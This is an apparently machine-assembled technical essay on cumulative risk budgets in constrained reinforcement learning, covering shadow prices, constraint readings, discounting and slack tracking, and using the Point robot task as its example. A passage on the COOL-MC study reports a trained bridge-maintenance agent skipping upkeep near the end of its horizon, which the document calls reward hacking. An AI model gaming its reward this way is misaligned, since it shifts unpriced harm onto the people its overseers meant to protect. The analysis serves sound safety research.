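# How agents spend a cumulative risk budget, and whether people would endorse it

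## What a cumulative risk budget is and what it promises

A cumulative risk budget is a limit on the total harm, or the total chance of harm, that an agent may incur over a whole task or period. The agent decides when to incur it. The idea is defined most precisely in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers there use such budgets to stop an agent from behaving unsafely to get more reward. Outside computing, a legal cap on a worker's yearly dose of radiation works in much the same way.

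One example is Point, a small simulated robot that moves on a flat floor and has two controls, one for turning and one for driving forward or back. Its task is to reach a marked circle, the goal, and each time it arrives, the simulator moves the goal somewhere new. Eight other circles are hazards. The robot can drive straight across them, and sometimes that is the shortest way. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the robot and the task at OpenAI in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt both in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a larger suite that researchers still use.

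Each run of the task, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout before each run. According to Safety-Gymnasium's task page *Goal*, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The robot also incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a hazard, so a robot that takes ten steps to cross a hazard accumulates a cost of 10. The budget is 25 per episode, which allows the robot to spend 2.5 per cent of its steps in hazards. The simulator does not enforce this limit. Ray and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the human designer, and they used 25 in all their own experiments.

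When Ji and colleagues trained the robot with PPO, a common learning algorithm that ignores cost, it earned a reward of 26.32 per episode and incurred a cost of 48.20, nearly twice the budget. TRPO-Lagrangian, which takes the limit into account, reduced the cost to 22.87, within the budget, and the reward to 18.99.

### The model behind the budget

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: it gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Running the policy from start to finish produces an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps, with reward $r_t$ and cost $c_t \ge 0$ at step $t$. Adding these up over the whole episode gives its total cost and its total reward:

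$$C(\tau)=c_0+c_1+\dots+c_{T-1}, \qquad R(\tau)=r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{T-1}.$$

Both vary from one episode to the next, because the layout varies and the policy may act at random. The usual objective therefore concerns averages. With $d$ for the budget, the agent's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \le d .$$

The slack at step $t$ is the unspent part of the budget, $d-\sum_{j<t} c_j$. Point starts with a slack of 25 and has 15 left after taking ten steps to cross one hazard. In the ordinary version of the task, the robot can't observe its slack. Its sensors register its own motion and the directions of the goal, hazards and vase, but not how much of the budget it has spent.

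Much of the theory replaces the plain sum with a discounted one, $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Even at $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Ji and colleagues use in training, a hazard step halfway through the episode counts for less than a hundredth of a hazard step at the start. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, follow the common compromise of training on discounted costs and judging the finished policy on the plain sum.

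Ray and colleagues argue for setting a limit rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward for each hazard step, because nobody can work out in advance which penalty yields which level of safety. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe agent, and too large a one may give an agent that learns nothing. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which less cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. This second claim is open to dispute, and it matters a good deal because the model treats policies with mean costs of 24 and 2 as equally acceptable.

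They also respond to an objection from researchers who work on aligning AI systems with human intentions. A designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so a constraint may only move the problem from one to the other. They reply that people can teach an agent costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" carries over from task to task. Even so, a budget limits only the harms that the cost function counts. Point's floor holds one fragile vase as well as the eight hazards, and in this version of the task hitting the vase adds no cost. A robot could knock it about in every episode without using any of its budget.

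### Cost with a price on it

Most algorithms for this problem turn the limit into a price. They form the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and look for the policy that maximises it while adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. For any fixed $\lambda$ the agent simply maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, a step through a hazard is worth taking when it brings more than 0.3 of extra reward over the rest of the episode. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average cost of recent episodes exceeds $d$ and lowers it when the average falls short.

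*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows why this works with the toy problem of minimising $x^2$ subject to $x \ge 1$. The answer is $x=1$, with value 1. If we drop the constraint and minimise $x^2+\lambda(1-x)$ instead, the minimum is at $x=\lambda/2$ and has value $\lambda-\lambda^2/4$. That value is highest at $\lambda=2$, where $x$ and the value are both 1, so the right $\lambda$ reproduces the constrained answer. It also measures how much the minimum changes when the constraint is relaxed. Relaxing it to $x \ge 0.99$ lowers the minimum by about 0.02, or 2 per unit of relaxation. Economists call such a number a shadow price. In a CMDP, it is the extra reward that one more unit of budget would allow.

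The textbook result relies on a convex shape that reinforcement learning problems lack. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the result still holds for these problems, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly inside the limit, as a robot does by parking outside every hazard. The core of the proof is that policies can be mixed. Given the best policy for a small budget and the best policy for a large one, some third policy visits each state and takes each action with frequencies halfway between theirs, so its average reward and average cost are also halfway between. The best reward for the middle budget is therefore at least the midpoint of the other two. Because this is true for any two budgets, the curve of best reward against budget is concave, which means that each additional unit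 of budget adds no more reward than the unit before it. The slope of the curve at $d$ is the shadow price.

For Point, the figures from Ji and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much reward each additional hazard step allows. The constrained policy earned 7.33 less reward than the unconstrained one and had 25.33 fewer hazard steps, a difference of about 0.29 reward per hazard step. This is an average over a wide range, and the two policies came from different algorithms, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. As long as a larger budget would allow more reward, the best policy uses the entire allowance on average, because leaving any unspent would mean giving up reward.

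Knowing the shadow price is not always enough to keep an agent within its budget. Suppose the robot had only two routes, a cautious one with reward 10 and cost 0, and a bold one with reward 20 and cost 50. Under a budget of 25, it does best by tossing a fair coin before each episode, for a mean reward of 15 and a mean cost of exactly 25. One more unit of budget would let it take the bold route in another 2 per cent of episodes, raising the mean reward by 0.2, so the shadow price is 0.2. At that price, the bold route is worth $20-0.2\times 50=10$, the same as the cautious one. An agent that knows only the price could therefore take the bold route every time and spend double the budget. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) states the general point that the set of policies that are best at the right price differs from the set that solves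 the constrained problem.

Some kinds of limit have no adequate penalty weight. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single live state and two actions, where the limit applies to the highest cost at any moment instead of the total. The example has a strict gap between the constrained optimum and the best result that any penalty weight can certify. Tetteh and Fleming also point out that the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit when neural networks represent the policy, as they do in all the experiments above.

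### Four ways to stay within 25

In the coin-toss example, the robot meets its budget even though about half of its episodes end with a cost of 50. Whether that counts as staying within 25 depends on which of four common readings of the limit one uses.

The CMDP above requires compliance on average, $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$. A hard budget is much stricter and requires compliance in every episode, with probability one, $\mathbb{P}(C\le d)=1$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, including this one; some of the others limit each step instead of the total. An intermediate option requires compliance with high probability, $\mathbb{P}(C\le d)\ge\eta$, where the designer picks $\eta$, say 0.95. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists this option among the standard cumulative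 constraints.

The remaining reading looks at the worst episodes and averages them. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du \ \le\ d,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. With 100 test episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, it is the average of the ten costliest.

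Tetteh and Fleming give an example where these readings differ. A policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. If those frequencies are the policy's true probabilities, the verdicts under a budget of 25 are as follows.

| Reading | Condition | Result | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 25$ | mean cost 10 | yes, with room to spare |
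| In every episode | $\mathbb{P}(C\le 25)=1$ | ten in 100 overspend | no |
| With high probability | $\mathbb{P}(C\le 25)\ge\eta$ | probability 0.90 | yes at $\eta=0.90$, no at $\eta=0.95$ |
| In the worst tail | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)\le 25$ | worst tenth averages 100 | no |

The average still limits how often bad episodes can happen, but only loosely. Since costs are never negative, a mean of 25 allows at most one episode in four to reach 100, and at most one in forty to consist entirely of hazard steps. It gives almost no protection against small overruns. If 96 episodes in 100 cost 26 each and the other four cost nothing, the mean would be 24.96, still under 25.

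A high-probability limit has the opposite weakness: it doesn't account for the size of an overrun. If the cost of the ten bad episodes rises from 100 to 1,000, the chance of staying within budget is still 0.90, but the mean rises to 100 and the tail average to 1,000. CVaR reflects both how often the agent overspends and by how much. It still allows single episodes to exceed the budget, since a tail of nine episodes at 20 and one at 70 averages exactly 25. CVaR also has a second setting, $\alpha$, which the designer chooses. At $\alpha=1$ CVaR is the plain mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the single worst outcome. The policy in the table passes once $\alpha$ reaches 0.4, because the average then includes thirty clean episodes along with the ten bad ones.

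The choice of constraint matters in practice because the learning algorithm responds only to the constrained quantity. Tetteh and Fleming note that under an expected-cost limit, two policies with the same mean cost change the multiplier by the same amount, even if their costs are distributed very differently across episodes. In the trained agents they measured, costs in the tail reached several times the budget.

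### Contacts counted and chances taken

So far the budget has counted events, and anyone with a recording can check whether the robot spent 25 steps inside a hazard. A budget can also count probabilities. If the hazards were replaced with an open stairwell, the robot might be allowed a 1 per cent probability of falling in per episode. Ten passes along the edge, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a fall, would then use up the allowance even if the robot never fell.

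Wachi and colleagues write this kind of limit as a bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and they connect it to the counting kind with an inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one unsafe step})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Control engineers use the right-hand side as a cautious stand-in for the left, because a sum over steps is far easier to handle than the probability of a joint event. How cautious it is depends on how the unsafe steps cluster. For the policy in the table, the chance of touching a hazard at all is 0.10 and the expected number of hazard steps is 10, so the bound is a hundred times too high and, being above 1, uninformative about a probability. A fall that ends the episode can happen only once, so the two sides are equal, and a 1 per cent allowance for falling is an expected-cost limit with $d=0.01$. The hard reading of that limit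 would forbid every fall, leaving no allowance.

Luck also affects the two budgets differently. A robot that speeds past the edge of a hazard and happens to stay outside uses none of a budget of realised cost, but it uses some of a budget of probability because it risked entering. Somebody has to estimate that probability, since it doesn't show up on a recording as a contact would, and the record of how much budget has been used is only as accurate as the estimate.

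Point's budget is somewhere between the two. Entering a painted circle injures nobody, but the circle stands for a place where something might go wrong. Ray and colleagues assume that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. On that assumption, 25 counted steps are 25 equal portions of risk, whichever steps they are.

That indifference to timing applies to all four readings, because each takes only the episode's total as its input. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose also tracking the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which would be 25 for 25 hazard steps in a row and 1 for 25 scattered ones. Under the budget alone, Point complies equally well whether it drives through hazards for its first 25 steps and avoids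 them for the remaining 975, saves its allowance until step 900, or spreads it over the whole episode. This leaves open how an agent that maximises reward spends such a budget, and whether the people exposed to the risk would accept the pattern if they could see it.

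## Why an agent spends its budget early, late or all at once

A limit on total cost leaves the timing open, so the timing depends on where the reward is. Suppose that spending $c_t$ units of budget at step $t$ brings a reward of $f_t(c_t)$, and that each further unit at the same step brings a little less than the one before. The agent's problem is

$$\max \sum_t f_t(c_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t c_t \le d .$$

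Take a plan in which the last unit spent at step 10 brings 0.2 of reward, while one more unit at step 900 would bring 0.5. Moving a unit from step 10 to step 900 leaves the total cost unchanged and raises the reward by about 0.3, so the plan can't be the best one. Such swaps stop paying only when the last unit brings the same reward at every step where the agent spends anything:

$$f_t'(c_t)=\lambda .$$

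The shadow price $\lambda$ is the same at every step, so the agent takes a risk wherever the reward per unit of risk exceeds $\lambda$, whether early or late. It spends nothing on steps where even the first unit of risk would bring less than $\lambda$ in reward.

The same rule can therefore produce any pattern of spending. Suppose Point, the simulated robot with a budget of 25 hazard steps, will pass three shortcuts. Each has room for 25 hazard steps, and they bring rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 per hazard step. If returns don't diminish within a shortcut, the best plan spends the whole budget on the one that brings 0.5, whether the robot reaches it at step 50 or at step 950. If returns diminish, the robot divides its budget among the shortcuts.

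Under an expected-cost limit, the same $\lambda$ applies to every step of every episode, regardless of how much the agent has already spent. A robot that has already spent 40 still crosses the next hazard if the crossing earns enough reward, because episodes with less spending bring the average down. In Point's task, the layout is random and the goal keeps moving, so good shortcuts should turn up about as often late as early. With a constant $\lambda$, spending should therefore be roughly even when averaged over many episodes, but bunched within each one.

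### The corner and the straight

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates the rule with a racing car. The driver wants to reach the goal as fast as possible with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a wall during the race. The car never follows its planned line exactly, so the driver keeps a safety margin between the line and the wall. A margin of uniform width can meet the limit, and so can one that is narrow at the corner and wide everywhere else. The second is faster because going close to the wall at the corner shortens the path, while going close to it on the straight gains nothing.

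The planner splits the total risk limit $\Delta$ into shares $\delta_i$, one for each step. The chance of any failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so the plan stays within the limit if step $i$ fails with probability at most $\delta_i$ and the shares add up to no more than $\Delta$. Ono and colleagues compare this to dividing a scarce resource among competing uses. The method wastes little of the allowance when failures at different steps are independent, and a limit of 1 per cent then gives a true risk of about 0.99 per cent. In the worst case, violating one of $N$ constraints means violating them all, and the true risk is only $\Delta/N$.

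When the car's position errors follow a normal distribution, each share corresponds to a margin measured in standard deviations. In a race of ten steps, with one at the corner, equal shares of 0.01 per cent require a margin of 3.72 standard deviations at every step. If the driver cuts each of the nine shares on the straight to 0.001 per cent, the margin there widens to 4.26. The corner's share can then rise to 0.091 per cent, which narrows its margin to 3.12. The driver gives up about half a standard deviation of space on the straight, where there is room to spare, and gains slightly more than that at the corner, where space is more useful.

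Uncertainty can also lead this kind of plan to take more of its risk late. Position errors typically build up over time, although feedback control can slow their growth. As their standard deviation grows, accepting a little more risk lets the planner cut the safety margin by more metres. If each metre of margin adds the same delay at every step, a planner that fixes the shares in advance should therefore give later steps a larger share of the risk budget.

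Ono and Williams introduced a method for finding the best shares, called iterative risk allocation, in 2008. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, adapt it to a wider control problem. Their version works as follows:

1. Divide the allowance equally among all time steps and all boundaries that the vehicle might cross.
2. Find the best controller for those shares, and calculate the risk it actually runs at each step and boundary.
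3. Wherever the actual risk is below the share, reduce the share part of the way towards it.
4. Add up the risk this frees and divide it equally among the places where the controller used its full share.
5. Repeat until the objective, a cost to be minimised, barely changes.

Step 3 doesn't worsen performance, since the current plan still satisfies the reduced shares. Step 4 can only help, because it loosens constraints that were limiting the controller.

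Pilipovsky and Tsiotras tested the method on a simulated 300-kilogram spacecraft approaching another in orbit. It has to stay inside a line-of-sight region for 15 steps of four seconds each, with at most a 3 per cent chance of leaving it. The true chance was 1.23 per cent with equal shares and 2.998 per cent after reallocation. They regard this as a success because the equal split was overly conservative and the new plan matches the specification. But they also report that the objective, which combines control effort with distance from the target, improved only slightly. The optimiser more than doubled the probability of failure for a small gain because nothing in the problem rewards leaving risk unused.

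### What discounting does to the timing

So far, a unit of reward or cost has counted the same whenever it occurs. With discounting, a unit at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^t$. A small example shows how much depends on which quantity the designer discounts. An agent has four steps, numbered 0 to 3, and a budget of 15. Spending $c_t$ at step $t$ brings a reward of $\ln c_t$, so the marginal reward is $1/c_t$. Write $\gamma_r$ for the discount on reward and $\gamma_c$ for the discount on cost. The best plan satisfies

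$$\frac{\gamma_r^t}{c_t}=\lambda\gamma_c^t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\gamma_r}{\gamma_c}\right)^t .$$

The budget then determines $\lambda$. With a discount factor of 0.5, the results are:

| What the designer discounts | Spending at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 | 15 |
| Reward only | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 15 |
| Reward and cost | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 |
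| Cost only | 3.75, 7.5, 15, 30 | 56.25 |

Discounting reward alone leads the agent to spend more than half its budget at the first step. Discounting both reward and cost removes this front-loading but more than doubles the true total cost. In that case, the agent starts with 15 and spends 8, which leaves 7. A unit of cost at the next step counts only half as much, so those 7 will cover 14 units. The agent spends 8 of the 14, and the remaining 6 become 12. After it spends another 8, the remaining 4 become 8, and it spends them all at the last step, for a total of 32. When only cost is discounted, later harm uses less of the budget while the reward it brings keeps its full value, so the agent leaves most of its spending to the end.

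The plan with discounted reward has a well-known counterpart in economics. In 1931 Harold Hotelling asked how fast the owner of a mine should extract a fixed stock. His answer, known as Hotelling's rule, is that the price net of extraction cost must rise at the rate of interest. If it rose more slowly, the owner would do better to sell now and invest the money, and if it rose faster, to wait. In the example, the marginal reward doubles at each step, from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2 and then 1, as the rule would require at an interest rate of 100 per cent per step. Unlike a mine owner, a robot can't earn interest on its reward, and its designer chooses its discount factor.

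Published formulations differ in how they discount reward and cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) discounts reward but not cost, the combination that gives 8, 4, 2, 1. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) applies the same discount factor to both. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) allows the two factors to differ.

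One reason to discount cost is that learning can break down otherwise. In *SaFormer* (2023), two existing methods for learning from recorded data became extremely unstable and exceeded the limit when the experimenters left cost undiscounted. The experimenters set the limit at 400 for discounted cost and 4,300 for the plain sum. Using the same number for both can allow far more risk than intended. For example, at a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that spends a quarter of its 1,000 steps in hazards has a discounted cost of about 25 but a true cost of 250.

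The table describes an agent that fixes its whole plan at step 0 and discounts everything from there. Tetteh and Fleming train their agent, OQ-SAC, on discounted values and score it on plain totals, but it won't necessarily reproduce the table's patterns, because it chooses each action by weighing predicted future reward against predicted future cost from the current state. The discount starts afresh at every step, so immediate reward and immediate cost always count in full. In the four-step example, such an agent would spend $1/\lambda$ at every step, whichever discount factors the designer chose. Discounting would still distort choices whose consequences come late. At a discount factor of 0.99, a cost that arrives 200 steps after the action counts for 13 per cent of its true size.

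### Episodes that may stop early

A discount factor can also stand for the chance that the episode continues after each step. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets its discounted measure of safe arrival this way, with a random horizon. If an episode has a 50 per cent chance of stopping after each step, a reward at step $t$ is worth $0.5^t$ times as much in expectation as the same reward at step 0, because the agent may never reach step $t$.

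The effect of possible stopping on timing depends on whether the budget limits expected cost or the cost of every episode. Under an expected-cost limit, the chance of stopping reduces expected cost and expected reward by the same factor, so the agent spends 8 at every step it reaches. Its average cost is 15, but its cost is 32 in the one episode in eight that runs to the end. A hard budget must hold in that episode too, so the planned costs must add up to 15 without any discount for the chance of stopping. Expected reward is still discounted, so the best plan is to spend 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The agent spends more at the start because the episode may stop before it can use what it saved.

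The effect reverses when the harm itself ends the episode. Suppose the robot works beside an open stairwell and a fall ends the run. If $V_{t+1}$ is the value of continuing after step $t$, net of the price of later risks, the best probability of falling, $p_t$, satisfies

$$g_t'(p_t)=\lambda+V_{t+1},$$

where $g_t(p_t)$ is the reward the robot gains at that step by accepting the risk. Early in the run, a fall forfeits nearly all the reward still to come, and at the last step it forfeits nothing. If the robot has 20 units of reward ahead of it, a 0.1 per cent chance of falling costs 0.02 in lost reward on top of the shadow price. That extra charge shrinks as the run goes on, so the robot should take its larger risks late even though $\lambda$ never changes.

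### Not knowing what comes later

The constant-price rule assumes that the agent knows what its later opportunities will be worth, at least on average. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether to spend its budget now or save it. Suppose a robot has 25 units to spend and can earn 0.3 per unit in the first half of its task. In the second half it may be able to earn 1 per unit or nothing at all. If it spends everything in the first half and the second half offers 1 per unit, it misses 17.5 of reward. If it saves everything and the second half offers nothing, it misses 7.5. If it spends 7.5 units in the first half and saves the other 17.5, it misses at most 5.25 in either case.

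A robot that knew the odds would not need to hedge. To maximise expected reward, it would save the whole budget if the chance of a good second half exceeded 30 per cent, and otherwise spend it all at once. An agent trained over many episodes comes closer to knowing the odds, because it has learned how often good opportunities come later. Its estimate becomes unreliable when conditions change after training.

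*Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case, in which an adversary may choose the rewards and costs and the learner can't overspend. It measures the learner's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of what the best of several given strategies would earn. If one strategy spends the whole budget in the first half of the task and another spends it in the second, any algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to the task's length. Researchers call this the spend-or-save dilemma.

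Braverman and colleagues' main result is that the difficulty depends on how far the strategies' cumulative spending drifts from a common schedule. Let $D$ be the largest gap at any moment, $F$ the number of strategies and $T$ the number of rounds. If the learner sees the current reward and cost before it acts, the best achievable regret is of order $D\sqrt{\log F}$, however long the task lasts. If it must act first, the order is $(D+\sqrt{T})\sqrt{\log F}$. These bounds assume that reward per unit of cost is bounded and that the learner can choose fractional mixtures of actions.

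The simplest example is a stream of balls that alternate between red and blue. The learner sees the value of each ball and may take any fraction of it, up to a total of half the balls in the stream. Its goal is to do nearly as well as someone who takes every red ball or someone who takes every blue one. The number of balls those two have taken never differs by more than one, and the learner can keep its regret constant however long the stream is.

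This gives a reason to pace a budget even if spending it evenly has no value in itself, because a schedule protects an agent that doesn't know which period will be best. The protection is limited, since the guarantee compares the learner only with strategies that stay near the schedule. If the best strategy in hindsight spent everything in the first hour, $D$ is large and the bound is weak. The paper's motivating examples are auctions, drone control and resource allocation, but its mathematics applies equally to a hard budget of safety cost.

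Tomashevskiy uses a simpler pacing rule to limit a simulated car's actions. At each step, the rule divides the remaining risk budget by the number of steps left, and a filter blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds that amount. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers the limit further. Across four driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. Tomashevskiy compared the same policy with and without the filter, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from pacing.

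The rule works best when costs come in small amounts, as they do in these tasks, where cost rises as the car gets closer to other vehicles. Point's cost, however, is either 0 or 1 per step. With a budget of 25 units over 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025, which blocks every hazard. If the robot spends nothing, the threshold passes 1 only when fewer than 25 steps remain. The robot may then spend every remaining step in a hazard, so a rule meant to spread the cost would push all of it to the end.

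### Slack that is about to expire

Unspent budget usually has no value once the episode is over. An agent that can observe its slack and has more of it than it can use therefore faces a price near zero in the final steps, and risks with very little reward become worth taking. A budget that reloads at fixed intervals creates the same incentive before each reload, unless the agent can carry the remainder forward. (An agent that replans with a fresh budget raises a separate problem of accounting.)

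Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, looked for this behaviour in an agent that maintains three simulated bridges over 20 years. The agent has a budget of ten units of money, which resets every four years with no carry-over. Each year it can do nothing to a bridge, or pay 1 unit for minor work, 2 for major work or 4 for replacement. For each year the bridges survive, it gets a higher reward if it spends less. Gross calculated the exact probabilities of different outcomes under the trained policy instead of estimating them from sample runs.

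The agent did not spend down its budget before the reload. The chance that it ever ran out of money was about one in a million. Gross then fixed one input so that the policy always received the signal for the last year of a cycle, and the chance fell to 0.4 in a million. With the signal fixed at the third year, the chance was nearly 5 in a million. Gross suggests that the policy had not learned to exploit the reload. Another explanation is that a budget that almost never runs out has a shadow price close to zero throughout, so the agent gains nothing by rushing to use it. In this task, every unit spent also lowers the reward.

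The end of the whole 20 years did change the agent's behaviour. Gross fed the policy false dates to make it always act as if it were in the final four-year cycle, and the probability that a bridge failed rose from 3.55 to 7.5 per cent. The agent isn't penalised for collapses after year 20, so it can save money by skipping maintenance near the end. Gross calls this a form of reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Because the agent behaved this way for all 20 years, the 7.5 per cent figure overstates how much extra risk it takes in a normal run. The deterioration rates were mostly artificial, and Gross trained the policy with a single random seed. Even so, the experiment shows an agent shifting risk towards the end of its task, even though it almost never ran out of money.

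### Cost against time in trained agents

Evaluations of safe reinforcement learning mostly report totals per episode, which don't show when the cost occurred. But Tetteh and Fleming ran one OQ-SAC policy on each of their tasks for 40 episodes and plotted the cumulative cost at every step. In the selected locomotion tasks, where simulated bodies have to move without exceeding a speed limit, the cost stayed near zero. In the navigation tasks, the episodes with the highest cost accumulated violations over substantial parts of the run. Tetteh and Fleming report no concentration of cost at the start.

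These plots are a weak test of front-loading. On three of the four navigation tasks, the worst tenth of OQ-SAC's episodes averaged costs of about 360 to 470 in the main evaluation. That many violations must spread over much of the episode, whatever the agent's tendency. OQ-SAC also uses the same discount for reward and cost, doesn't observe its slack, and applies a fixed penalty to predicted cost, so there is little theoretical reason to expect it to front-load.

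Front-loading by trained agents is therefore still a prediction. The effect should be clearest in an agent that observes its slack, has a hard budget and works in episodes that may stop at any moment. A fair test would be to train two agents on the same task, both with a hard budget and observable slack, but one with fixed-length episodes and the other with episodes that stop at random. Plotting how much of the budget each agent uses on average at each step, among episodes still running, would show whether the second agent spends more of its budget early.

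## What an agent does when little of the budget is left

Suppose the robot Point has spent 23 of its 25 hazard steps with half the episode left. Depending on how its designer interprets the budget, the best policy may be to continue as before, to sacrifice almost any amount of reward to avoid hazards, or to stop trying to stay within the budget.

### An average limit ignores past spending

Under an expected-cost limit, low slack changes nothing, because the shadow price stays the same however much the robot has already spent. If $y$ is the cost it has incurred before step $t$, from then on it maximises

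$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward still to come}]-\lambda\,\bigl(y+\mathbb{E}[\text{cost still to come}]-d\bigr).$$

Later actions cannot change $y$ or $d$, so a policy that uses only the current state and the time can do as well as one that also tracks how much of the budget it has spent, provided the state includes everything that affects future rewards and costs.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* that an agent often needs to know how much of its budget is left, even when the limit applies only on average. In their example, two safe paths to a goal cross, and a robot at the crossing must know which path it came by, because switching from one to the other would break the limit. Suppose the budget is 25, and the first path uses 20 before the crossing and 5 after it, while the second uses 5 before and 20 after. A robot that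 arrives by the first path and leaves by the second uses 40.

A robot with a hard budget therefore needs to know its slack at the crossing, but a robot with an average limit doesn't. If it takes each path half the time and picks its exit at random, it spends an average of 12.5 before the crossing and 12.5 after it, which adds up to exactly 25. A quarter of its episodes cost 40, and another quarter cost 10. Still, Sootla and colleagues report steadier training and better performance under average limits when the agent observed its slack and they adjusted the budget during training. Observing slack may help an agent learn even when the best policy doesn't require it.

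### A hard budget makes slack part of the state

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies episodes that end as soon as the total cost exceeds the budget, as when a robot's battery runs out. In one example, the budget is 0.5 and the agent chooses between two actions. The first always costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The second costs either 0 or 1, with equal chance, and leads to a reward of 0.8. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, so an agent that only has to keep its average cost within the budget prefers the second. But if overspending ends the episode, the second action earns its reward only half the time, for an average of 0.4, so the first is better.

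Another of their examples shows why the agent must know its slack. The budget is again 0.5. The first step offers no choice and uses either none of the budget or all of it, with equal chance. (Chen and colleagues set the higher amount at 1, which would exceed the budget by itself, so 0.5 works better.) The agent then chooses between two actions. The first uses no budget and has a reward of 0.5, and the second uses 0.5 and has a reward of 1. The agent should take the second action if it has 0.5 left and the first if it has nothing left, for an average reward of 0.75. An agent that can't observe its slack averages only 0.5, however it mixes the two actions, because the second action, compared with the first, gains 0.5 when the budget covers it and loses 0.5 equally often when it doesn't.

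Tiny differences in the remaining budget can also change which action is best. Chen and colleagues describe an agent with $b$ left and three actions that use slightly less than $b$, exactly $b$ and slightly more than $b$, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Slightly more budget would double the reward the agent can earn, and slightly less would reduce it to zero. These jumps make learning under a hard budget difficult when actions can use any amount of it. Chen and colleagues suggest tolerating a small overrun or penalizing the agent in proportion to it.

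Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn a hard budget into an ordinary learning problem. (The name stands for "safety augmented".) They add the slack $z_t$ to what the agent observes, starting from $z_0=d$, and update it after each step:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor for cost. Without discounting, the update simply subtracts the latest cost. They also replace the reward once the slack is negative. In terms of rewards instead of the costs they use, the agent receives

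$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0,\end{cases}$$

where the designer chooses the penalty $n$. Because the change affects only the environment, any standard learning algorithm can then train the agent. If the designer varies the starting budget during training, a single policy can learn to handle a whole range of budgets.

Discounting makes unspent slack grow, because the slack is divided by $\gamma$ at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that has 10 units left and avoids hazards for 100 steps ends up with about 27. A robot with little slack can therefore wait for its budget to recover, although the true total it has spent never falls.

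In principle, the penalty $n$ should be infinite, so that no reward could justify overspending. But an infinite penalty makes a 1 per cent chance of overspending as bad as a 99 per cent chance, so a robot whose every action carries some risk can't use it to choose the safer ones. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows, and in practice they use a large finite $n$.

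With a finite penalty, the agent becomes less careful towards the end of a fixed-length episode. Suppose Point has no slack left and can gain $g$ by passing close to a hazard, with probability $p$ of touching it. If $m$ steps remain and the robot would otherwise earn $V$ over them, the pass is worthwhile when

$$g>p\,(V+mn).$$

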